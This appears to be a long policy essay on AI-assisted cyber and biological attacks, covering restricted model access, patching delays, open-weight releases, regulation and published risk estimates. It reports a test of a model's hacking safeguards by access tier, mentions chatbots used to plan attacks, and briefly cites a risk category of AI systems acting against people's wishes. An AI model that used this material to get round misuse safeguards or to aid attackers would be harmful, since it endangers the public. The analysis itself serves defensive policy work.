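On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* names Apple, Microsoft, Google, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

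The programme began with about 50 organisations. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). At the time, it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than three months later, on August 28. The selected defenders therefore had a head start of 143 days.

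In October Anthropic opened its strongest models to more security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its general models block most security work, but vetted teams can now apply for one of three levels of access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards on 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for teams with basic defensive access, and none for teams Anthropic had approved to simulate attacks. For the approved teams, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. A criminal who took over a basic account would gain little, but the same limits stop defenders with basic access from using the model to check how an attack would unfold.

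### What the partners found, and what got fixed

In the first month the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By the end of July the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. But a flaw that has been found stays dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix.

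Fixing went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. It was early to judge, since the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days, and the count may miss some fixes because not all are announced. Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks, though that figure presumably leaves out the flaws still waiting. Several maintainers were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

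Checking the reports became another bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Anthropic began sending unreviewed reports to projects that agree to receive them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program, had rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed nine.

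VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, also followed Anthropic's public record of its open-source findings. On November 2 the record listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, only 15 more fixes than in early September. The count of fixes is too low, because VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, or about 63 a month. In May Anthropic had estimated that its scans up to then would yield nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws. At that rate, dealing with them would take about five years.

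Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the May data, objected that Anthropic would not release details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which it takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attackers are unlikely to exploit a flaw that the developer learned of first and fixed, so a successful programme would also produce a low figure.

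### Setting the lag against patching times

Suppose a closed model makes a new class of flaw easy to find, defenders get it at once, and attackers have to wait for an open-weight model. Then

time left to find a flaw = lag − time to write the fix − time to install it

AISI's estimate of four to seven months, or roughly 120 to 210 days, can stand for the lag.

Browsers have the fastest fixes. On October 20, Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) announced a version of Chrome with 353 security fixes. Google had learned of the six most serious flaws between October 3 and October 15, so the fixes took 5 to 17 days. Installation is mostly automatic. Internet News' *Google Chrome wins browser updating race* (2009) reported that 97% of Chrome users had a new version within 21 days. That figure is old, but GitHub's *How we think about browsers* (2022) similarly found that over 70% of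 visits came from the latest version of a browser and 18% from the one before.

Businesses are slower. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* describes a study of more than 13,000 organisations by the telecoms company Verizon. The organisations had fully patched only 26% of the flaws in the study, all of which attackers were already using. The median time to fully patch a flaw was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The data end in October 2025, which Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes was before the surge in flaws found by AI.

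The table's figure for industrial equipment is an estimate rather than a measurement. It is based on the assumption that a plant can install updates only at a yearly shutdown, so a fix waits six months on average.

| Setting | Writing the fix | Installing it | Time left to find the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 17 days (slowest of the six) | 21 days | 82 to 172 days |
| Business server | 14 days (Anthropic's average) | 43 days | 63 to 153 days |
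| Industrial equipment | 14 days (assumed) | 180 days (assumed) | −74 to 16 days |

With the 143-day head start they actually had before GLM-5.3, defenders would have had 105 days to find a typical browser flaw in time and 86 days for a server flaw. They would have had to find a typical flaw in industrial equipment 51 days before they got the model.

The server figure is for a typical organisation, and attackers can look for ones that patch more slowly. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) used records from Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with data, and counted a flaw as a separate case on each system it affected. It found that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after a US government agency listed the flaw as under attack, and 9% had no realistic prospect of being closed. Organisations fixed more cases than in any earlier year, but the total had grown from 68.7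 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that people can't patch much faster than this and that the work has to be automated, though Qualys sells such automation and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The formula also assumes that attackers learn nothing from defenders, but published fixes can guide them, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed. Once a fix is published, the lag between models offers no further protection, and safety depends only on how quickly users install the fix. Chrome Unboxed reports that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, so attackers have far more fixes to study.

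To shorten the wait, Google is testing two Chrome security updates a week instead of one, according to Android Enterprise Community. A downloaded fix usually takes effect only after the user restarts the browser (TechRepublic, *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities*), so Google is also developing a way to replace parts of Chrome while it runs.

A power station cannot copy this, but it can keep its control systems off the public internet, require a second proof of identity at login and log activity so that staff notice an intruder. These measures don't depend on knowing about a particular flaw, so a plant can start on them before any model finds one. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic also began a programme in October with 11 firms that work on industrial security.

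### Biological defences

The lag between closed and open models is less certain in biology than in hacking, though in SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2, which covered both fields, it was a few months. After an open model is released, a group would still need perhaps a year or more to get materials and practise. Defenders may therefore have more time than they do against hacking, but most of their work in biology also takes longer.

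Screening DNA orders is the quickest defence to improve, because updating the software takes only months. Companies that make DNA compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening programs had missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. By then the programs' makers had prepared an update, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

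Making every company screen takes longer, and screening is only as effective as the least careful seller. The MIT study that Amodei cites suggests that careless sellers are common. Under a 2024 US framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 a presidential order gave officials 90 days to replace it, and the deadline passed without a replacement. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory, but the European Parliament and member governments must approve it first. Moving from proposal to enforcement would normally take two or three years, several times the lag in hacking.

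Early detection limits how far an outbreak spreads before anyone responds. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers and look for anything unusual, including organisms they have never seen. Suppose infections double every four days. A system that raises the alarm at 1,000 infections instead of 10,000 gains

4 × log₂(10) ≈ 13 days

That is valuable for tracing contacts and closing borders, but it is much shorter than the time a vaccine takes. Such a system also needs laboratories, staff and months of baseline data, so a country without one would probably need a year or two to build it.

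Vaccine developers can't start on an unknown pathogen until somebody has identified it. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later. Vaccinating half the world took until about the end of 2021. The G7 countries have backed a goal of 100 days from identification to a vaccine ready for use. The adaptation buffer can help only indirectly, by giving governments time to build factories, test general vaccine designs and plan trials. But in August 2025 the US government cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Britain authorised first.

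Protective equipment is more dependable, because a good respirator blocks an airborne germ whether or not anyone has identified it. Reusable respirators also keep for years, but factories cannot multiply their output in a few weeks. In March 2020 US health officials said the country had about 1% of the respirators it would need for a year of a severe pandemic. A government that placed orders today could plausibly equip its essential workers within one or two years. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps would protect everyone else indoors, though installing them in most public buildings would take much longer.

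### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for weaknesses. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that in both invasions and hacking, when both sides increase their efforts, the increase can help attackers at first and defenders later. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

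Their military example is a long border with few guards. If both armies grow a little, the attacker gains enough troops to exploit the gaps, but the defender still can't close them. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides no longer gives the attacker an opening.

A simple calculation shows the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has N flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share p of them independently. If defenders fix all the flaws they find, attackers are left with

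N × p × (1 − p)

If there are 100 flaws, attackers have 9 usable ones when each side finds 10% of them, 25 when each finds half, 9 again when each finds 90%, and about 1 when each finds 99%. More searching by both sides therefore increases the danger until each finds half the flaws, and reduces it after that.

But finding a flaw does not fix it. If defenders fix in time only a share f of the flaws they find, attackers are left with

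N × p × (1 − f × p)

With f = 0.4, the number of usable flaws rises from 40 when each side finds half of all flaws to about 58 when each finds 90%, and to 60 when each finds them all. If f is 0.5 or less, defenders never reach the second phase, in which they gain. On this reasoning, the slow repair of open-source software is a bigger problem than a shortage of AI for finding flaws. The developer of a modern browser may be nearing the second phase, but the owner of an old factory may never reach it.

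Biology differs because defenders can't remove the weaknesses. Better AI can help find a vaccine against one pathogen, but people remain vulnerable to others, and each vaccine has to reach billions of people. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works. Respirators and clean air come closest to a general defence, since they work against nearly anything that spreads through the air. Enough of them could in principle shift the advantage to defenders in the same way, but that would take physical equipment on a huge scale, which AI makes only a little cheaper.

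The pattern also assumes that attackers and defenders grow together. That may be too pessimistic about terrorism, because governments and large companies can outspend any terrorist group many times over. However, they may not do so before an attack.

### Contain, adapt or regulate?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* for keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists, much as governments do with fissile material. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and requiring safeguards against misuse. They think attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure, and the patching times above support their view of infrastructure.

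Containment can work only until others can build or publish an equally capable model. Perfect security at Anthropic would not have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3. Chip controls might have delayed that release, but the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. The case Hendrycks and colleagues make for containment is stronger in biology, where even an extra year could let governments finish screening rules or stockpile respirators.

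Toner accepts that capabilities will spread and wants society to use the time before they do to prepare. Project Glasswing is close to a trial of her approach. Large companies used the time well, but volunteers received more reports than they could handle. Her proposal therefore depends on money and staff for repairs as much as on early access to models. It would fail outright if a dangerous capability arrived in a field where nobody had begun to prepare.

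Regulating open weights by capability falls between these positions. A developer could publish most models freely, but would have to delay or withhold any that passed a set level of danger. Özcan and colleagues observe that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in mid-2025 were about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule for everything "open" would make little sense. Based on the table's figures, delaying a release by six months would leave 106 to 196 days to find an industrial flaw, compared with little or no time without the delay.

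Such a rule needs tests that reliably identify dangerous models, and the tests in biology are not yet good enough to set a sharp limit. It also needs China's agreement, because Chinese developers publish most of the leading open-weight models. If only Western governments adopted the rule, they would delay their own developers while everyone could still download Chinese models.

The three positions conflict less than they appear to. Toner supports temporary restrictions, and Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned mainly with weapons of mass destruction, not ordinary crime. They disagree mainly over how long a restriction can last and whether defenders would finish their work in that time. For hacking, the record of 2026 supports adaptation, with short delays to open releases where infrastructure is at risk. For help with biological weapons, a long delay is much more useful and has fewer drawbacks,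 because few legitimate users need the most dangerous knowledge and developers can filter much of it from the training data.

### The case that open models help defenders

Restricting a model leaves most defenders without it. Project Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations by June, while Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A volunteer or a small hospital is unlikely to get access early, but either could use an open-weight model without applying for it.

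Defenders can also lose access to a closed model overnight. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, and that in December Anthropic stopped all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. There may be good reasons for both decisions, but a foreign company that relied on these models for security would have had no say in either.

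Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, according to The Next Web. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

Delangue's argument is strongest for organisations with skilled staff who can act on what a model finds. It is weakest for organisations that already have more fixes than they can install, since an open model would find more flaws for them to fix and help attackers find the same flaws. Releasing the model to vetted defenders first and publishing it later would keep much of the benefit if the early group included the people who write the fixes. The argument hardly applies in biology, because a hospital gains little protection from a model that can explain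 how to make a pathogen.

### Which open-weight models do current rules reach?

The United States has no federal rule that stops a developer from publishing a dangerous model. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for hacking risks and so far excludes open ones. A California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and makes no exception for open weights, but it mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 did not reach that level.

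The EU's AI Act goes further. It excuses open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The threshold can still miss capable models. A common estimate of training compute is

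6 × parameters active at a time × tokens of training data

DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but probably only after it has appeared, when people may already have copies that a fine would not remove.

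China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web, thinks Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, and both companies presented these as their own decisions.

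## How likely is a catastrophic AI-assisted attack?

No catastrophic AI-assisted attack is known to have happened, so researchers cannot estimate the chance of one from past records. Instead, they split an attack into parts and estimate each one, or ask experts for an overall figure. Their central estimates for a human-caused epidemic range from about 0.1% to 1.5% a year, depending on whom they asked and how much they assumed AI would help.

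### Multiplying the parts

Most of the models have the same form:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × harm if every step succeeds

Each p is the chance of passing one step, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. AI can change any of the terms, and small changes compound. If AI raised the number of attempts, the chance of passing each of two steps, and the harm from a successful attack by 30% each, expected harm would be about 2.9 times as high (1.3⁴).

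Errors in the inputs compound too. If five inputs could each be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 3^√5 ≈ 12 in either direction. The estimate will also be too high if it leaves out a necessary step, or too low if it leaves out another route to the same harm.

Kempkey and colleagues express likelihoods in words rather than numbers. They judge it "likely or probable" that more conflict outside the great powers would increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, particularly biological terrorism. This avoids false precision, but a reader can't tell whether the increase would be 5% or fivefold.

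### GovAI's model of a lone attacker

The most detailed public model is in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the AI policy nonprofit GovAI. It estimates the chance that one to five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000.

Righetti compares today's risk with a future in which AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables 10 more in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a known virus in a laboratory within three months. It also helps people write attack plans that a panel of judges finds satisfactory. Active Site's trial with mid-2025 models fell far short of the first result, though its tasks and participants were different.

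The table shows Righetti's central inputs. The last column is their product, the expected number of people each year who both try and are able to succeed.

| Group | People with enough money | Could make the virus, without → with AI | Would get past screening, police and practical obstacles | Would try in a given year, per million | Able attackers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.006 → 0.012 |
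| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 33% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.002 → 0.044 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 33% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.001 → 0.013 |

The total rises from about 0.009 to 0.069 able attackers a year, or from one every 115 years to one every 15. Righetti assumes that one release in five grows into an epidemic, so the yearly risk is

without AI: 0.0087 × 20% ≈ 0.17%

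with AI: 0.069 × 20% ≈ 1.4%

Righetti's published figures, 0.15% without AI and 1.05% with it, are slightly different because they come from simulations that draw each input from a range. Their ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. Righetti estimates that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. Righetti's expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, or about 50,000 if AI also helped people identify more dangerous viruses.

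(Righetti's summary table labels the fourth column as the share who would be caught or stopped. The published results fit much better if it is the share who get through, which is also how the model defines it.)

### Which inputs matter most

Most of the increase comes from greater success in the laboratory. Changing only that input raises the yearly risk from 0.17% to about 0.8%, while changing only people's willingness to try raises it to 0.23%. Biologists with doctorates make up 70% of the able attackers in the model without AI, but graduates become the largest group with AI, at 63%, because there are so many of them.

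The summary table uses the same chance of getting past obstacles with and without AI, although AI help with planning should raise it. If it rose to 67% for everyone, the risk with AI would be about 2.5% a year.

Righetti rates the evidence as high for the number of people and the deaths in an epidemic, but as low for laboratory success, willingness to try, and the chance that a release spreads. A tenfold error in the estimate of willingness would change the model's result tenfold. The model's rates imply that two or three people a year already spend at least a month trying to turn a virus into a weapon, if those who would fail are as willing as those who would succeed. That would be about 50 attempts in 20 years, but hardly any are known. Nearly all of them may have ended unnoticed, or the rates may be too high.

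How much an AI system raises the risk of an attack depends partly on how long people persist. Righetti estimates from past plots and a survey that only 32% of those who put in a month's effort would continue for three months, and only 8% for a year. A system that helps only patient people would therefore add little risk. To add more, it would have to make the work quick enough for people who would otherwise give up.

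Six experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and supplied their own inputs. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it. All of these figures exclude attacks by state programmes or larger organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo, and attacks with agents that do not spread from person to person, so Righetti suggests treating them as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

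### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, collected forecasts of the overall risk from a larger group of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

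The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the written test of laboratory troubleshooting. The forecasters gave similar answers.

The experts also expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus. The median risk estimate in that scenario was 1.25%, of which AI accounted for 0.95 percentage points. The estimate fell by 0.85 points, to 0.4%, if frontier models were closed and hard to misuse and the law required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

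The 0.4% forecast assumes those conditions, which hold only in part at the end of 2026. The most capable models are closed, but other developers publish open-weight models that are months behind them, and screening is still voluntary or only proposed in the main Western markets.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, before the study came out. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied a risk of 1.5% from then on. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters later in 2025, the median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. This suggests that people find a test score alarming while it is hypothetical and discount it once a model achieves it, although the two groups were not the same, so it doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. The discounting may be right, since o3's score did not translate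 into a clear benefit for novices in the laboratory.

After learning the results of Active Site's trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The forecasters gave a median of 0.7% when asked to suppose that 25% of AI users and only 5% of the others succeeded in a repeat of the trial. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore roughly double the risk they forecast, presumably because it would not affect attackers' willingness, their secrecy or the spread of the disease.

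### Nine models of cyberattacks

Hacking is common enough for analysts to start from real data. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to ransomware, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by a leading state. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the financial damage. They based their figures for attacks without AI on incident records and expert review, then estimated how each figure would change as AI solved harder tasks on two hacking tests.

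The AI of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors dominated across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. The estimated risk was much higher still if AI could reliably solve every task on both tests. Models at the end of 2026 are probably closer to that level than to that of late 2025.

Two scenarios showed no increase, but this is weak evidence that AI leaves those attacks unaffected. The nine human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the others, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. These simulated experts sometimes predicted less benefit from a more capable AI than from a weaker one, which makes no sense when the stronger AI can do everything the weaker one can. The human experts made similar mistakes. One gave a figure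 for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it.

On the one scenario both groups assessed, the human experts predicted a far larger increase than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their models are more useful for finding where experts disagree. The human and simulated experts largely agreed on an attacker's chance of passing each step, but not on how many attackers there would be or how much damage they would do.

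A simpler forecast, of cybercrime losses, can be checked soon. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert predicted losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031 the forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion, more than double the 2025 losses even with slow progress.

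### The Belfer Center's nine predictions

A forecast can also describe how an attack would happen without saying how likely it is. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, wrote it with several others, including Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members.

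Casper explained part of the reasoning in an interview with Pazzanese, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper thinks the broad type of attack is fairly predictable, because developers and government institutes already concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risks. Casper also expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

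Predictions about a first attack have no deadline, so nobody can test them until an attack happens. Even then, investigators might struggle to determine which model the attacker used, especially if it was an open-weight model on a private machine. The expectation about safeguards is also hard to disprove, because a closed model that helped with a major attack would look poorly safeguarded in hindsight.

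The likelihood depends heavily on what counts as "AI-enabled". Boko Haram has used chatbots to plan conventional attacks, and one of these may already have caused more than 50 casualties. A definition limited to cyber, biological and chemical attacks would exclude it, and even under a broader one, investigators would need to know whether the chatbot's advice made any difference. If help with guns and explosives is the most likely danger, as the Breaking Defense article argues, the first major AI-assisted attack may be a bombing that nobody immediately connects with AI.

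### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, they asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated "dangerous capabilities" the most severe risk and gave it a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if no new precautions are taken (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

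This probability covers a category that includes harm from accidents and from AI systems that act against people's wishes, so it is not the probability of a terrorist attack. Deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks was a separate category, which ranked third. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so a large enough rise in fraud could count as catastrophic even if no one died.

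The table shows how much the published estimates differ in what they measure.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attackers cause an epidemic with over 10,000 deaths | One year | 0.15%, or 1.05% with more capable AI |
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 2028 | 0.3%, then 0.2% after the trial |
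| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The 2026 panel gave a one-in-four chance that a major event, if it happened at all, would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 15%. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a category of harm that mostly requires far more deaths. They also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

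1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks overlap, so the figure the estimates really imply is lower, but it is still probably higher than most of the experts would accept if asked directly. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies, so the ranking is more informative than the numbers. The 2026 panel ranked deliberate misuse lower. It most often expected a major event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and it placed deliberate use of AI as a weapon in a second tier of causes.

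### Almost no base rate, and overlapping experts

No lone attacker is known to have caused an epidemic, but that is weak evidence about which estimate is right. If the yearly risk had been 0.15% for the past 50 years, the chance of seeing no such epidemic would be 93%, and at 1.05% it would still be 59%. The next decade will not settle the question either, because even at the higher rate there is a 90% chance of no such epidemic in that time.

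Agreement between the studies cannot fully make up for the missing record, because the studies are not fully independent. Righetti also worked on the Forecasting Research Institute's study and used its survey to help choose the inputs for GovAI's model, so the similar results partly reflect the same opinions counted twice. Casper and Malcolm Murray, lead author on the cyberattack models, both co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of its co-authors served on its panel. Specialists in a small field read the same papers and can share the same mistakes. For example, most of the forecasters overestimated how well the novices in Active Site's trial would do.

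Individual forecasts also varied widely before the experts saw one another's answers. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. This range narrowed considerably after the experts saw the trial's results and the other forecasts. Some of that agreement reflects new evidence, but experts may also have changed their forecasts to avoid standing out.

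### Attacks nobody has thought of

Every model leaves out attacks that its makers did not imagine. *Dark Speculation* sorts possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An estimate based on past attacks covers only the first group. The paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then independently estimate their probabilities and costs. Repeating this would gradually move disasters out of the unimagined group.

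A US government terrorism insurance programme has asked American insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive material through Atlanta. Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

The method estimates the damage from attacks better than their frequency. An insurer knows what the buildings in central Atlanta are worth, but has no special knowledge of how many people want to attack them. A vivid scenario can also seem more likely than it is, because each added detail makes the story more convincing but less probable. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds that analysts often base the threats they anticipate on speculative worst cases rather than demonstrated use.

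### Using the estimates

An estimate such as 1% a year is too uncertain to treat as fact, but its order of magnitude can still guide decisions. Righetti values the additional deaths in the AI scenario at about $100 billion a year. Even if the real figure were fifty times lower, at $2 billion, a safeguard that removed half of the added risk would be worth $1 billion a year. Cheap measures such as DNA screening can therefore be justified without knowing which estimate is right, but the case for an expensive measure, such as ending the release of all open-weight models, depends much more on the exact number.

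The risk models are also more reliable for comparing scenarios than for estimating total risk. If willingness to attack is ten times lower than Righetti assumes, both the 0.15% and the 1.05% estimates fall tenfold, but AI still multiplies the risk by seven. That ratio depends mostly on how many more people AI enables to do the laboratory work, which trials can measure. Governments would learn more from a repeat of Active Site's trial with current AI models than from another survey of the same experts.
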